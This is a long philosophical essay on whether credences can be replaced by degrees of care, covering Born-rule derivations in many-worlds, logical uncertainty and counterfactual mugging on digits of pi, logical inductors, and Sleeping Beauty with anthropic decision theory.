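They start from a general standard for whether a new theory matches an established one. The new theory must fit the data already collected, and any result of those experiments that would have refuted the old theory must also refute the new one. Otherwise, a "theory" that allows objects to move in any way at all would be as good as Newton's mechanics, since no motion contradicts it.

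If physicists had found frequencies wildly at odds with the Born rule, they would have given up standard quantum mechanics. For a follower of Deutsch and Wallace, though, the data would have contradicted neither the physics, since the quantum state allows every run of results, nor the axioms of rational choice, since those don't rest on experiments. According to Dawid and Thébault, the proof predicts how rational people will bet, and losing a bet doesn't refute the theory it was based on.

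They illustrate this with a theory about heaven. If there is an afterlife, anyone who bet on it before death receives a million pounds there, and anyone who bet against it receives one pound. According to the theory, the chance of an afterlife is one in a million. Since nobody can collect anything if there is no afterlife, the only sensible bet is that there is one. Someone who then learns that there is no afterlife has no reason to reject the theory, because it made that outcome almost certain.

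Dawid and Thébault also see a conflict with ordinary scientific reasoning. Suppose a radioactive isotope has always decayed according to some rule other than the Born rule. Any sensible person would bet that it will continue to, but someone who accepts Deutsch and Wallace's proof must keep betting on the Born rule. If the data do fit the Born rule, experience already gives us reason to bet on it, and the proof seems to add nothing.

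March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, answers that the proof was never about what a convinced believer should do come what may. It fixes a conditional credence, the one an agent should have in a result *given* many worlds and a certain quantum state. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.9 in many worlds with a state that gives "up" a weight of 0.9, and a credence of 0.1 in a rival theory on which "up" has a chance of 0.5. She sees five ups in ten trials. Many worlds gives her sequence a weight of about 0.000006, and the rival gives it a probability of about 0.00098. Her credence in many worlds with that state falls from 0.9 to about 0.05. (She might also suspect that the source prepares a different state, if she had left some credence for that.)

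On this reading, only someone who gave no credence to any rival would go on betting by the Born rule while the isotope's decays failed to match it. March points out that evidence can't change the mind of someone that certain about any subject. James Read suggested a similar defense in 2018, that people who see the wrong frequencies will stop believing in many worlds, so the proof will no longer apply to them. As March notes, conditionalizing can never lower a credence of 1, and people with a lower credence should be hedging their bets from the start.

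March's answer to the charge of redundancy depends on distinguishing two quantities that are both called "branch weight". One is the squared amplitude, which comes from the quantum state. The other is how much a rational agent should care about a branch, which Greaves and Myrvold's agent estimates from frequencies. Alice may learn from a long run of results that she should care about "up" nine times as much as "down". Unless something connects that number to the squared amplitude, it is not evidence for many worlds, and a different number would not have been evidence against it. The Deutsch-Wallace proof is meant to supply the connection.

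This is a good reply to Dawid and Thébault's main charge, but it makes the evidence for many worlds depend on the proof. Someone who rejects Wallace's axioms, as Price and Kent do, loses both the advice about betting and the reason to think that Alice's ten results bear on many worlds.

One could instead adopt the Born rule as a further assumption, as Greaves is prepared to do. Dawid and Thébault accept that evidence could refute this version, but they think it explains very little. They compare it to a theory of gases that lacks Newton's force law, so it can't be used to derive how fast the molecules move. Its supporters measure the speeds and add the observed distribution to the theory. The resulting predictions are correct, but they would have been correct whatever the observed distribution was, because the supporters can adjust what they add to fit it.

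The comparison is a little unfair to Greaves. Squared amplitudes come from the quantum state, so once she has said that care should follow them, she can't adjust the weights to fit new data. Her one added assumption covers every experiment, though she doesn't explain why it holds.

### The observers who are misled

Adlam argued in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) that decision theory doesn't solve the problem. In *Against Many Worlds* (2026), Adlam and Barandes try to show that nothing could. In their view, physicists can arrive at a law such as the Born rule by postulating it, deducing it, or generalizing from observations, and the many-worlds interpretation rules out all three.

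Adlam and Barandes think a postulate fails because branches aren't part of the basic physics. We can't add an axiom about them, just as we can't add an axiom that tables are yellow if chemistry already implies that there are tables. Deduction fails because premises that don't mention probability can't establish a conclusion about it. Adding principles of rationality doesn't help, because a skeptic can ask why she should follow them. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but "more likely" is what the argument was supposed to explain. Somewhere in the multiverse, some people ignore all good advice and prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after the *Seinfeld* character who tries doing the opposite of what seems sensible. Alice can't yet say that she will *probably* not be one of them.

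Adlam and Barandes's most fundamental argument is about generalizing from experience. In a world with a single history, nobody can prove that past regularities will continue, but they might, and science has to assume that they will. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible continuation of a past run of results occurs in some branch, so the assumption that regularities continue is false of the multiverse as a whole. Adlam and Barandes conclude that Alice could rely on it only by stipulating that she will be in one of the branches where they do continue, and that no observation could support this stipulation.

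Baxter replies that this assumes there is no probability law for branches, and his own postulate supplies one. He denies that adding it is like painting the tables yellow, because the quantum state already fixes the squared amplitudes and his postulate is only an interpretation of them. Two such laws can both imply that every sequence occurs but assign different probabilities to the one Alice records. Her evidence is that *she* recorded it, and she can use those probabilities to compare the laws in the ordinary way. So Baxter gets the same factor of 4.4 as Greaves and Myrvold, without mentioning care.

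He also notices that Adlam and Barandes must be counting each sequence once when they call well-behaved branches very rare. Suppose the first theory is true in Alice's case, so that "up" has a weight of 0.9. Her ten measurements favor the true theory only if at least eight of them are up, which happens in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences. If we count each sequence once, about 95% of them are misleading, but the 56 that favor the true theory have about 93% of the total weight. As the number of measurements grows, the well-behaved sequences make up a smaller share of all sequences but a larger share of the total weight.

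Baxter is right that the existence of all the sequences doesn't oblige anyone to count them equally, and Adlam and Barandes are right that nothing Alice observes could persuade someone who does count them equally. But Adlam and Barandes ask for more than ordinary chance can provide. They say that in a world where only one result occurs, people have good reason to match their credences to the process that selects it, because this leads to accurate predictions with high probability. That "high probability" is itself a chance, so someone who doubted that chances should guide belief would find this argument as circular as Adlam and Barandes find its many-worlds counterpart, in which Alice's successors predict accurately in branches with a high total weight.

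The remaining difference is whether someone who predicted a sequence other than the one observed was wrong about what would happen. She was if only one sequence occurs, but in the many-worlds interpretation the sequence she predicted also occurred. Baxter can still say that this person relied on the wrong probabilities. A defender of the caring measure can say that she cared too much about branches that deserved little care, but this assumes that there is a right amount to care. For branches, physics at least provides a candidate for that amount.

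### The same test for all possible worlds

Garrabrant thinks all mathematical worlds are equally real, so he has to choose the weights himself. The orderliness of our world therefore looks like evidence against his view. One reader of the post by Benya (Benja Fallenstein) argued that any theory that leads us to expect order has an enormous advantage over one that doesn't.

Garrabrant could try to answer by using Greaves and Myrvold's method with his own weights. He gives most of his care to simple worlds, so the order we see would support his view exactly as much as it supports the view that simple worlds are more real. But the method works equally well for every other distribution of care. Kokotajlo's believer in an orbiting teapot would find that each failure to see it fits his theory. Dawid and Thébault's complaint about adjustable weights was a little unfair to Greaves, but it is justified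 against Garrabrant, because he doesn't claim that his weights are objectively better than the teapot believer's.

Kokotajlo then applied the objection to a big experiment at a particle collider. He imagined that mathematicians could calculate what different simplicity priors predict, and that society was divided over which prior to use for the experiment. If the priors are beliefs, the result will count against one side, but if they measure care, the disagreement is ethical, and Kokotajlo thought that the experiment could not resolve or influence it at all. The losing side would say that they must be in a more complicated world than they had hoped, and that they had never made a prediction.

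Garrabrant did not reply about the collider. His reply about the teapot, that simple worlds would still matter more if he changed his mind, seems to commit him to Kokotajlo's description. Each side would go on caring as before. But the description makes the experiment sound less useful than it would be.

Suppose that two laws fit everything observed so far, but one implies that a detector will flash and the other rules it out. One side gives 99% of its care for worlds like ours to those with the flash, and the other side gives them 1%, so the two sides prepare very differently. If the detector then flashes, nothing that anyone does after seeing it affects the worlds without the flash, unless something like Omega links the two kinds of world. Both sides will therefore build their machines according to the law that implies the flash, even if the second side still cares 99 times as much about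 the worlds where that law is false.

The two sides may disagree again about the next experiment, and a scientist would want the first result to count. It can count for anyone who divides her care between the two sides' distributions. If someone gives half her care to each, then in worlds with a flash the winning side's distribution contributes 0.495 of her care and the losing side's contributes 0.005. After the flash, she will plan the next experiment almost entirely by the winning side's distribution, just as she would if she had started with equal credence in the two priors. Matolcsi divides his care among many distributions in this way, so he could learn from the collider.

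Kokotajlo's objection is therefore strongest against people who haven't hedged. A physicist who is certain of the losing prior won't learn to distrust it either, so this stubbornness isn't unique to the caring view. But we can tell the physicist that her prior might be wrong and that she should have given others some weight. Garrabrant can't say this to someone who cares wholeheartedly about the worlds without the flash. He can tell her that she may have misjudged her own values or miscalculated what they imply. If she has done neither, the flash gives her no reason, on his view, to care differently.

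## Does uncertainty about logic and mathematics resist replacement?

Uncertainty about a distant digit of pi is harder to replace with preferences than uncertainty about the detector's flash. The 10,000th decimal digit is 8, so anyone who bets on 7 will lose, whatever their preferences.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that people give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 0.1, although nobody had proved that pi's digits are normal, which would make all ten values equally common in the long run. But a sum over possible worlds cannot produce this 0.1, because the digit is the same in all of them.

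Ordinary probability theory has the same difficulty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. A statement can't be more probable than what it implies, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the claim. Only someone who already knew all of mathematics could obey this rule.

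In the discussion of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, a reader asked Garrabrant whether he cared about worlds where the 10,000th digit is 3 about as much as worlds where it is 7. He answered that he still uses probabilities for logical uncertainty and treats only indexical uncertainty as a matter of values. For him, indexical uncertainty includes uncertainty about which universe one is in, since he thinks they all exist. He said this was his view for now, and that he would treat logical uncertainty as a matter of values too if he came to believe that logically inconsistent universes also exist.

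His later work doesn't take that step. The 2016 paper assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. He has since argued that Bayesian probability suits only facts that a person neither knows nor influences. That limits its use but doesn't turn logical uncertainty into care. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) credits him with the idea that an agent's hypotheses might bargain over their weights. Such weights would no longer be plain beliefs, but Demski lists the details as an open problem.

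### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin in his story with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th digit is 8, and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. An even digit replaces tails and an odd digit replaces heads, with the same payments. An updateless agent that gives odd and even equal weight therefore pays. If its weights measure how much it cares about each world, it pays for the sake of a world where arithmetic makes that digit odd.

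*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (cousin_it, 2012) argues that an agent should pay Omega even after checking the digit of pi. Suppose an AI must write a successor that will meet Omega. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor can. The AI chooses only whether the successor will pay, and it receives the resulting gain or loss. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits of pi at all will accept, so it will write a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. The successor would then need a "logical prior", a fixed set of weights on the ways mathematics might have turned out, and would have to follow it forever.

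Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) shows how much you could lose this way. In its example, you want only paperclips. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given you a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given someone who wants only staples a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. This person now asks you to hand over your universe, because before you knew the digit, you would both have agreed that whoever received a universe would give it to the other.

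| | Paperclips if even | Paperclips if odd | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Swap | 10^20 | 0 | 5 × 10^19 |

The swap looks ten billion times better in advance. But the digit is odd, so you would end up with no paperclips, in return for paperclips that no consistent world contains. Dai wonders how far this reasoning should go, and whether you should also honor a deal you would have made before you knew that the *first* digit of pi was odd.

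### What would Omega be calculating?

Omega can find out what you would do if a coin landed tails by running your program with "tails" as its input. This is harder with a digit, because you might check it. Nesov's Omega therefore finds the part of the program that calculates whether the digit is even, makes that part return "even", and sees whether the program pays. The altered program contains no contradiction.

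Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, or if the odd digit were even. The answer depends on where Omega intervenes to make the digit even. An agent that knew Omega's method would want to rewrite its own code so that the intervention produced the profitable answer, and Dai concluded that every decision procedure would give the agent a reason to change it in some such case. He had no objection to a version where Omega merely tells the agent that the digit is even, since anyone can find out how the agent would respond by running its program on that message.

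He then suggested that an agent might pay without caring about impossible worlds. When its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or the agent is the altered copy inside Omega's test. The original and the copy would see the same result, so the agent learns nothing from the calculation and should act as if it didn't know the digit. This resembles self-locating uncertainty, which a caring measure can handle by spreading care over both copies. However, the two never exist together, because Omega doesn't need the altered copy if the digit is even and never asks the original for money if it is odd. The agent's credence that it is the copy is therefore its credence that the digit is odd.

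*The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* takes another approach, asking why Omega chose this particular computation. If Omega uses the first digit of a large tower of exponents, the digit will be even only about 39% of the time, because low digits are more common (Benford's law). If it uses a distant digit of pi, the digit will be even about half the time. Worlds where Omega chose a different number are consistent, so an agent can care about them. But this approach fails in a case cousin_it had already described, where the agent cares about only one world and that world's program tells Omega to use the millionth digit, leaving nothing to vary except the digit itself.

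### Caring about inconsistent theories

Cousin_it worked out a way to extend care to the impossible with Paul Christiano and others, and described it in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). The agent spreads its care over theories instead of worlds. One theory might add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to ordinary arithmetic, and another might add that the digit is odd. One of the two is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that paying Omega will make you rich and that it won't. But a proof that exploits the contradiction has to establish the real digit first, so it is very long. The agent samples valid proofs at random, favoring short ones, and uses them to estimate what each option leads to. Most short proofs never reach the contradiction, so the agent can reason about both theories as if they were consistent.

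Such an agent could still bet foolishly. Suppose someone offers to pay it $3 if the digit is even, provided it pays $1 if the digit is odd. If the agent cares equally about both theories, accepting is worth $1.50 − $0.50 = $1, so it may accept without calculating the digit. The notes therefore let the agent choose which program to run next, rather than which act to perform.

| | Straight bet | Omega's offer |
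|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without calculating | $1.00 | $4,950 |
| Calculate, and give up money only for a digit known to pay | $1.50 | $0 |

It now calculates the digit before the straight bet, and pays Omega whatever the digit is.

The agent must also keep its care separate from its own proofs. In a later discussion of updateless reasoning, one participant pointed out that a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, already updates whenever it proves something. Once it proves that the digit is even, all later reasoning in the theory excludes "odd", however much the agent cares about it. He suspected that building updateless reasoning on such a theory was as futile as building it on probabilities that have already been updated. The workshop's method avoids this by giving "odd" a theory of its own, but the agent's care then depends on which proofs happen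 to be short.

One of cousin_it's readers made the more basic complaint that statements about a digit belong to the agent's description of things and aren't something it can care about. This seems right unless inconsistent universes exist, a possibility Garrabrant was prepared to consider. In a coin-toss mugging, the payer can at least say what she is paying for, because the heads world is possible, but there is no consistent world where 8 is odd.

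### A market in theorems

The other option is to keep care for possible worlds but assign separate credences to mathematical statements. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price each day is the reasoner's credence in the statement. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians with a database of checked proofs, keeps adding theorems. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. Each trader must be fairly fast, meaning that its running time on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*.

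A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If someone proves the statement on day 100, the trader has risked $50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from two statements, A and B, that are both unprovable. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5. Once someone proves "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10.

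A *logical inductor* is a set of daily prices that no such trader can exploit. The main theorem is that a program can compute one. Each trader's orders must vary smoothly with the prices, so somewhere between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, it does neither. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

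If no fast method can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof won't be found for centuries. Every price converges to a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability.

These guarantees concern the long run, and the paper gives only poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it provides no way to choose which problems are worth thinking about. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the market meets the criterion, so the theory can't show that 0.1 is the right credence in a particular digit today. The universal prior leaves early credences similarly open, because evidence outweighs the choice of machine only eventually.

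This option uses impossible worlds too. The paper defines a "world" as any way of labeling statements true or false, and it values a trader's shares in every world that simple logic, applied to the theorems proved so far, hasn't excluded. Many of these worlds contain inconsistencies that nobody has found yet. The two options differ mainly once a proof excludes some of these worlds, because a logical inductor then stops counting them, while cousin_it's agent still cares about them.

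One could still call the prices degrees of care. The recipe for resetting the umbrella probabilities doesn't require rain to be possible, so bets on a digit can't separate belief from care any better than bets on the weather can. But some prices lead to unlimited losses whatever anyone's preferences are, because proofs determine what the shares are worth. Nothing comparable constrains Garrabrant's weights on universes.

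### The agent still has to work it out

Even if an agent's weights on possible worlds express only how much it cares about each one, and it knows them exactly, it still has to find the policy with the highest score. That score is a sum, so which policy scores highest is a mathematical fact, and a limited agent may not know it. If the calculation would take a year and the agent must act today, it has to act on an estimate. Dai's first algorithm already had a "mathematical intuition" for making such estimates.

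A defender of caring measures might also treat the estimate as care. The agent could give 0.7 of its care to the case where its first policy scores higher and 0.3 to the case where the second does. But it must then calculate which policy is better under these new weights, and it may be unable to finish that calculation either. Repeating the move always leaves another calculation whose answer the agent doesn't have.

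The regress stops for an agent that estimates nothing. The umbrella program that looks up stored products has no credences about arithmetic, although whoever filled in the table had to do the multiplication. So the argument applies only to agents that can't finish working out what their care requires, and doesn't show that everything that acts has logical credences. These agents must judge how likely further thought is to change the answer, and whether it is worth the time.

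Limited computation also gives an agent a reason to update on mathematics. To remain fully updateless, it would have to decide now how to respond to every conclusion its later thinking might reach. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the agent's present beliefs would have to contain all those possible later beliefs, even though they may be no larger than any one of them. Thinking first and then adopting the result may take much less computation. Demski doubts that an agent should fully trust its first prior anyway, so he doesn't regard this as a crude approximation to an updateless ideal. In the discussion of that piece, one of the original proposers of open-minded updatelessness explains that their version revises the prior in two cases, both of which can arise from thought alone: when the agent thinks of a new possibility and when it reflects on how to set priors.

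### Doubt about one's own values

An agent may not have finished working out how much it cares about each world. Garrabrant cares about universes according to their simplicity, but no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so he may be unable to work out the weight his rule gives a universe. Matolcsi expects to learn how to distribute his care only through long reflection. If there is a fact about where that reflection would end, he is unsure of it much as people are unsure of a distant digit of pi. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* compared learning a logical fact to learning what one's utility function is, and leaned towards refusing to pay Omega when the request depends on a digit.

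If an agent is unsure what she would care about on reflection, it seems she can replace that doubt by dividing her care. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she would care only about simple worlds, and a 0.2 chance that she would care only about dramatic ones. She can do 1 unit of good in simple worlds or 3 units in dramatic ones. If she divides her care 0.8 to 0.2, the options are worth 0.8 and 0.6, so she helps the simple worlds. She would make the same choice if she treated 0.8 and 0.2 as credences.

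Suppose she can finish reflecting before she chooses. If she is in doubt about which worlds she cares about, reflecting raises her expected score from 0.8 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4, because she will help whichever worlds she turns out to care about. If the 0.8 and 0.2 are simply how much she cares, she has nothing to find out, and reflecting is a waste of time.

A defender can repair the description with an idea from Demski's discussion of updateless agents that are learning what to value. His example is an agent that doesn't know whether vegetarians or meat-eaters are right. Vegetarian preferences are "nosy" if they count against eating meat even in the case where the meat-eaters are right, rather than only in the case where the vegetarians are. Demski found it plausible that nosiness acts like probability, since care given to one case is no longer available for the other.

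For example, suppose each side has one unit of care. The vegetarian side puts 0.7 on the case where it is right and 0.3 on the case where the meat-eaters are right, while the meat-eating side puts its whole unit on its own case. Vegetarian preferences then have 0.3 out of 1.3, or about 23%, of the influence in the meat-eaters' case. An updateless agent would never remove that share, however conclusive the argument for eating meat. Demski didn't want this from an agent that is supposed to learn. One participant thought nosy preferences were irrational. Another replied that if a mathematical universe contained an agent that had decided torture was good, it would be reasonable to hope that a cosmic ray flipped a bit and reversed its preferences.

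The caring description gets the woman's choice right if her preferences aren't nosy. She gives 0.8 of her care to the case where she would favor simple worlds on reflection, and 0.2 to the case where she would favor dramatic ones. In each case, she counts only the worlds she would favor. Reflecting first now scores 1.4, as it should. But if she can reach only one conclusion by reflecting, one of these cases is as impossible as 8 being odd. She has then weighted two answers to a question that has one right answer, which she could find by thinking. Her doubt is now about what she would conclude about the worlds, rather than which of them matter.

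The move would remove her doubt only if there were no such answer. For example, she might end up caring about simple worlds if she read one book first and about dramatic worlds if she read another, with neither conclusion more truly hers. Then she isn't ignorant of what she really values, and dividing her care between the two kinds of world may be the best she can do.

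## What becomes of anthropic probabilities?

When someone doesn't know where or when she is, several of the cases she is considering may be real in the same world, whereas at most one is possible when she doesn't know a digit of pi. Philosophers call reasoning from one's own existence or position anthropic reasoning, and they often test it on a story that Adam Elga discussed in 2000.

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

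*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) reprints Elga's short arguments for the two usual answers. The first is that Beauty already knew she would wake, so she has learned nothing and her probability of heads should stay at 1/2. The second is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads, so she should say 1/3. Elga chose 1/3, and David Lewis defended 1/2 the following year.

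*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) supports Lewis with Bayes's theorem. Waking can lower Beauty's credence in heads only if it was less likely on heads than on tails, and the researchers were certain to wake her either way. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga with an outsider, Prince Probability, who finds Beauty awake. If he is equally likely to visit on Monday or Tuesday, he starts with four equally likely cases, and finding her awake rules out heads on Tuesday. His credence in heads falls to 1/3, and it seems odd for hers to differ. A halfer can reply that the prince, unlike Beauty herself, could have found her asleep.

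*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) defines the two general rules behind these answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you keep the ordinary probability of each world, then treat yourself as randomly chosen from the observers in that world who belong to your "reference class". Under the self-indication assumption, you treat yourself as randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist.

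| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row is awkward for halfers. The researchers always wake Beauty on Monday, so they could wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. She would then have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads.

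### Three odds from one coin

*Probabilities are not the right concept* tries to settle the matter by asking how Beauty should bet. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. On Sunday, she has an even chance of winning $2 once or losing $1 twice, so she expects to break even. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

That calculation adds up the losses from the two wakings. If Beauty instead cares about the average result per waking, tails costs her only $1, and she breaks even when heads also pays $1. Her odds then correspond to a probability of 1/2, even though the coin and her memory are the same as before.

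Matolcsi gets a third answer by replacing the money with chocolate and assuming that Beauty thinks eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is no better than eating it once. At each waking, she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a random number generator gives a number below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* that makes her indifferent between the two.

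If she always bets on heads, she gets chocolate with probability 1/2. If she always bets on the generator and the coin lands heads, she has one chance, worth *p*. If it lands tails, she has two independent chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². She is indifferent when:

½*p* + ½(2*p* − *p*²) = ½

This simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, the answer is about 0.354. Matolcsi thinks a repeat is worth something but less than the original, so his answer would lie between 1/3 and 0.382.

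The 0.382 also depends on the generator producing a fresh number at each waking. If the same number is used at both wakings, betting on the generator gives her chocolate with probability *p* whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she is indifferent at *p* = 1/2.

| How chocolates count | Fresh number at each waking | One number for both |
|---|---|---|
| Each one adds the same value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
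| By the average per waking | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A repeat adds nothing | 0.382 | 1/2 |

A credence in heads shouldn't depend on how often somebody runs a random number generator. So at least in the bottom row, the method measures something other than belief.

### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong concludes that we should look for the right decision without using self-locating probabilities. The first of his three axioms is a form of diachronic consistency, under which Beauty can commit her later selves to a policy unless they will forget it or want something different. The second makes outside details irrelevant, so it doesn't matter how the agents came to face their choice if the agents, options, consequences and probabilities are the same. He needs the second axiom for a version of the problem with no Beauty on Sunday, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two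 identical people on tails.

The third axiom makes inside details irrelevant as well. If two problems have the same possible joint decisions, and these are worth the same to each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both. Two copies who think alike will decide alike, so one buying a ticket while the other refuses is not a possible joint decision. Someone who judges acts only by their effects may object, because neither copy causes the other's decision. Armstrong uses this axiom only for selfish agents.

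He then offers Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon costs £*x* and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The highest price she should pay depends on what she cares about.

| What she cares about | Expected value of buying | Highest price | Matching probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that the money serves | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Everyone's total wellbeing | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
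| The average wellbeing of her copies | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Herself, if her body makes her who she is | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Herself, if her psychology does | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, Beauty is selfless and cares more about the cause than about her own wellbeing. The last two rows differ over the case where the coin lands heads and the machine creates someone exactly like her in a different body. Beauty doesn't care about that person's losses on the bodily view, but on the psychological view she cares about them as if they were her own.

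A well-known fault of the self-sampling assumption is that its answers depend on who belongs to the reference class. Armstrong finds the same fault in average utilitarianism. If Beauty averages over her copies and one other person, her highest price is 4/7. With eight others it is 9/14, and with a huge population it approaches 2/3. The people she cares about take the place of the reference class, and it is less surprising that her choices depend on whom she cares about.

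This reasoning from the three axioms works only if the agents are identical. For agents who differ, Armstrong builds his theory on "linkings", which are restrictions on the joint decisions two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Agents who follow his theory adopt such linkings with anyone who will do the same, then maximize expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. He calls this the anthropic version of updateless decision theory.

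So the theory doesn't remove every probability, since the coin still has probability 1/2 in every row of the table. Anyone who wants a caring measure has to reinterpret that number separately, as equal care for the heads world and the tails world.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment to show what is wrong with the self-indication assumption. Physicists have two equally good theories. One implies a trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. If the second theory is true, there are a trillion trillion times as many observers he might be, so he offers odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favor, and even strong experimental evidence wouldn't change his mind.

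Armstrong assumes one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. If the philosopher wants to maximize total wellbeing, he should bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He doesn't need to think the large universe more likely, because winning there pays a trillion trillion philosophers, while losing in the small universe costs only one. If he is selfish, he ignores the others' winnings and bets at even odds.

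This makes the altruist's bet much less presumptuous, because he can agree with the physicists about the theories and still take bets that they would refuse. But the answer for the selfish philosopher holds only if he defines himself by his psychology. According to Armstrong's own table, a philosopher who defines himself by his body should bet as the self-indication assumption recommends, and he can't explain that bet by other people's winnings.

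The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument. If there will be a vast number of humans, we are surprisingly early, so the rule favors theories on which humanity dies out soon. Armstrong reproduces this apparent pessimism without raising the probability of extinction. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving. If it does, 10 trillion people will live in total, and otherwise 100 billion. An average utilitarian can choose a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives or one that pays £1 if a coin lands heads. The second is worth about 50 times as much to her, because a pound raises the average far more in a small population, where only the second coupon can pay. She therefore bets as though extinction were much more likely than survival.

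### Is there anything left to know?

*Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* argues that anthropic probabilities don't exist until someone specifies preferences. Saying that an event has a probability of 10% means that I would expect to see such events about a tenth of the time. When there are copies of me, it is unclear whether "I" means one of them, all of them or some weighted average.

Even if Beauty cares only about accuracy, she still has to decide whether being wrong twice is twice as bad as being wrong once, and her best credence in heads depends on the answer. Suppose she reports the same credence *q* in heads at every waking, and we measure her error by its squared distance from the truth, as Joyce's argument allowed. Heads gives an error of (1 − *q*)² once, and tails gives an error of *q*² twice. The expected total is smallest when *q* is 1/3. If we average the errors within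 each experiment instead, the best *q* is 1/2.

Halfers and thirders also agree about everything an outsider could check. The coin lands heads in half of the experiments, and a third of the wakings follow heads. On the policy view, Beauty has no further question to answer once she knows both figures and what she wants.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that defining probabilities by bets conflates separate things, and *Probabilities are not the right concept* acknowledges his doubts. Beauty's bets depend both on her credence and on whether she takes account of her choice at the other waking. The table shows the probability of heads that her odds would suggest if she values winnings at both wakings.

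| Her credence in heads | She counts only this bet | She counts both bets on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Someone who bets at 1/3 could therefore be either a halfer or a thirder. Carlsmith imagines a halfer who demands better odds because two of her will lose if the coin lands tails. When she walks out of the room, she still expects to see heads as confidently as she would after any other coin toss. He also compares asking whether a dog exists with asking whether one loves it.

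Matolcsi could answer that expecting something is a bet of time and attention, and that Beauty makes this bet twice if the coin lands tails. This explains why advice about what to expect might depend on how she counts the bets. It doesn't show that she expects nothing until she has decided how to count them, and people do form expectations without a theory of value. One reply in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is that anthropic beliefs may be basic, and that they are justified by general principles of good reasoning rather than by bets.

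Beauty is also uncertain about an ordinary fact, which is how the coin landed. Suppose a witness who is right nine times out of ten tells her, whenever she wakes, that it landed heads. A halfer's credence in heads rises to 0.9 and a thirder's to about 0.82. Both multiply their odds by nine, and so would an agent who only chooses policies, whether she adds or averages her winnings. So values can affect her starting odds, but not how much the testimony should change them. Her response to the testimony looks much more like uncertainty about a fact than like a preference.

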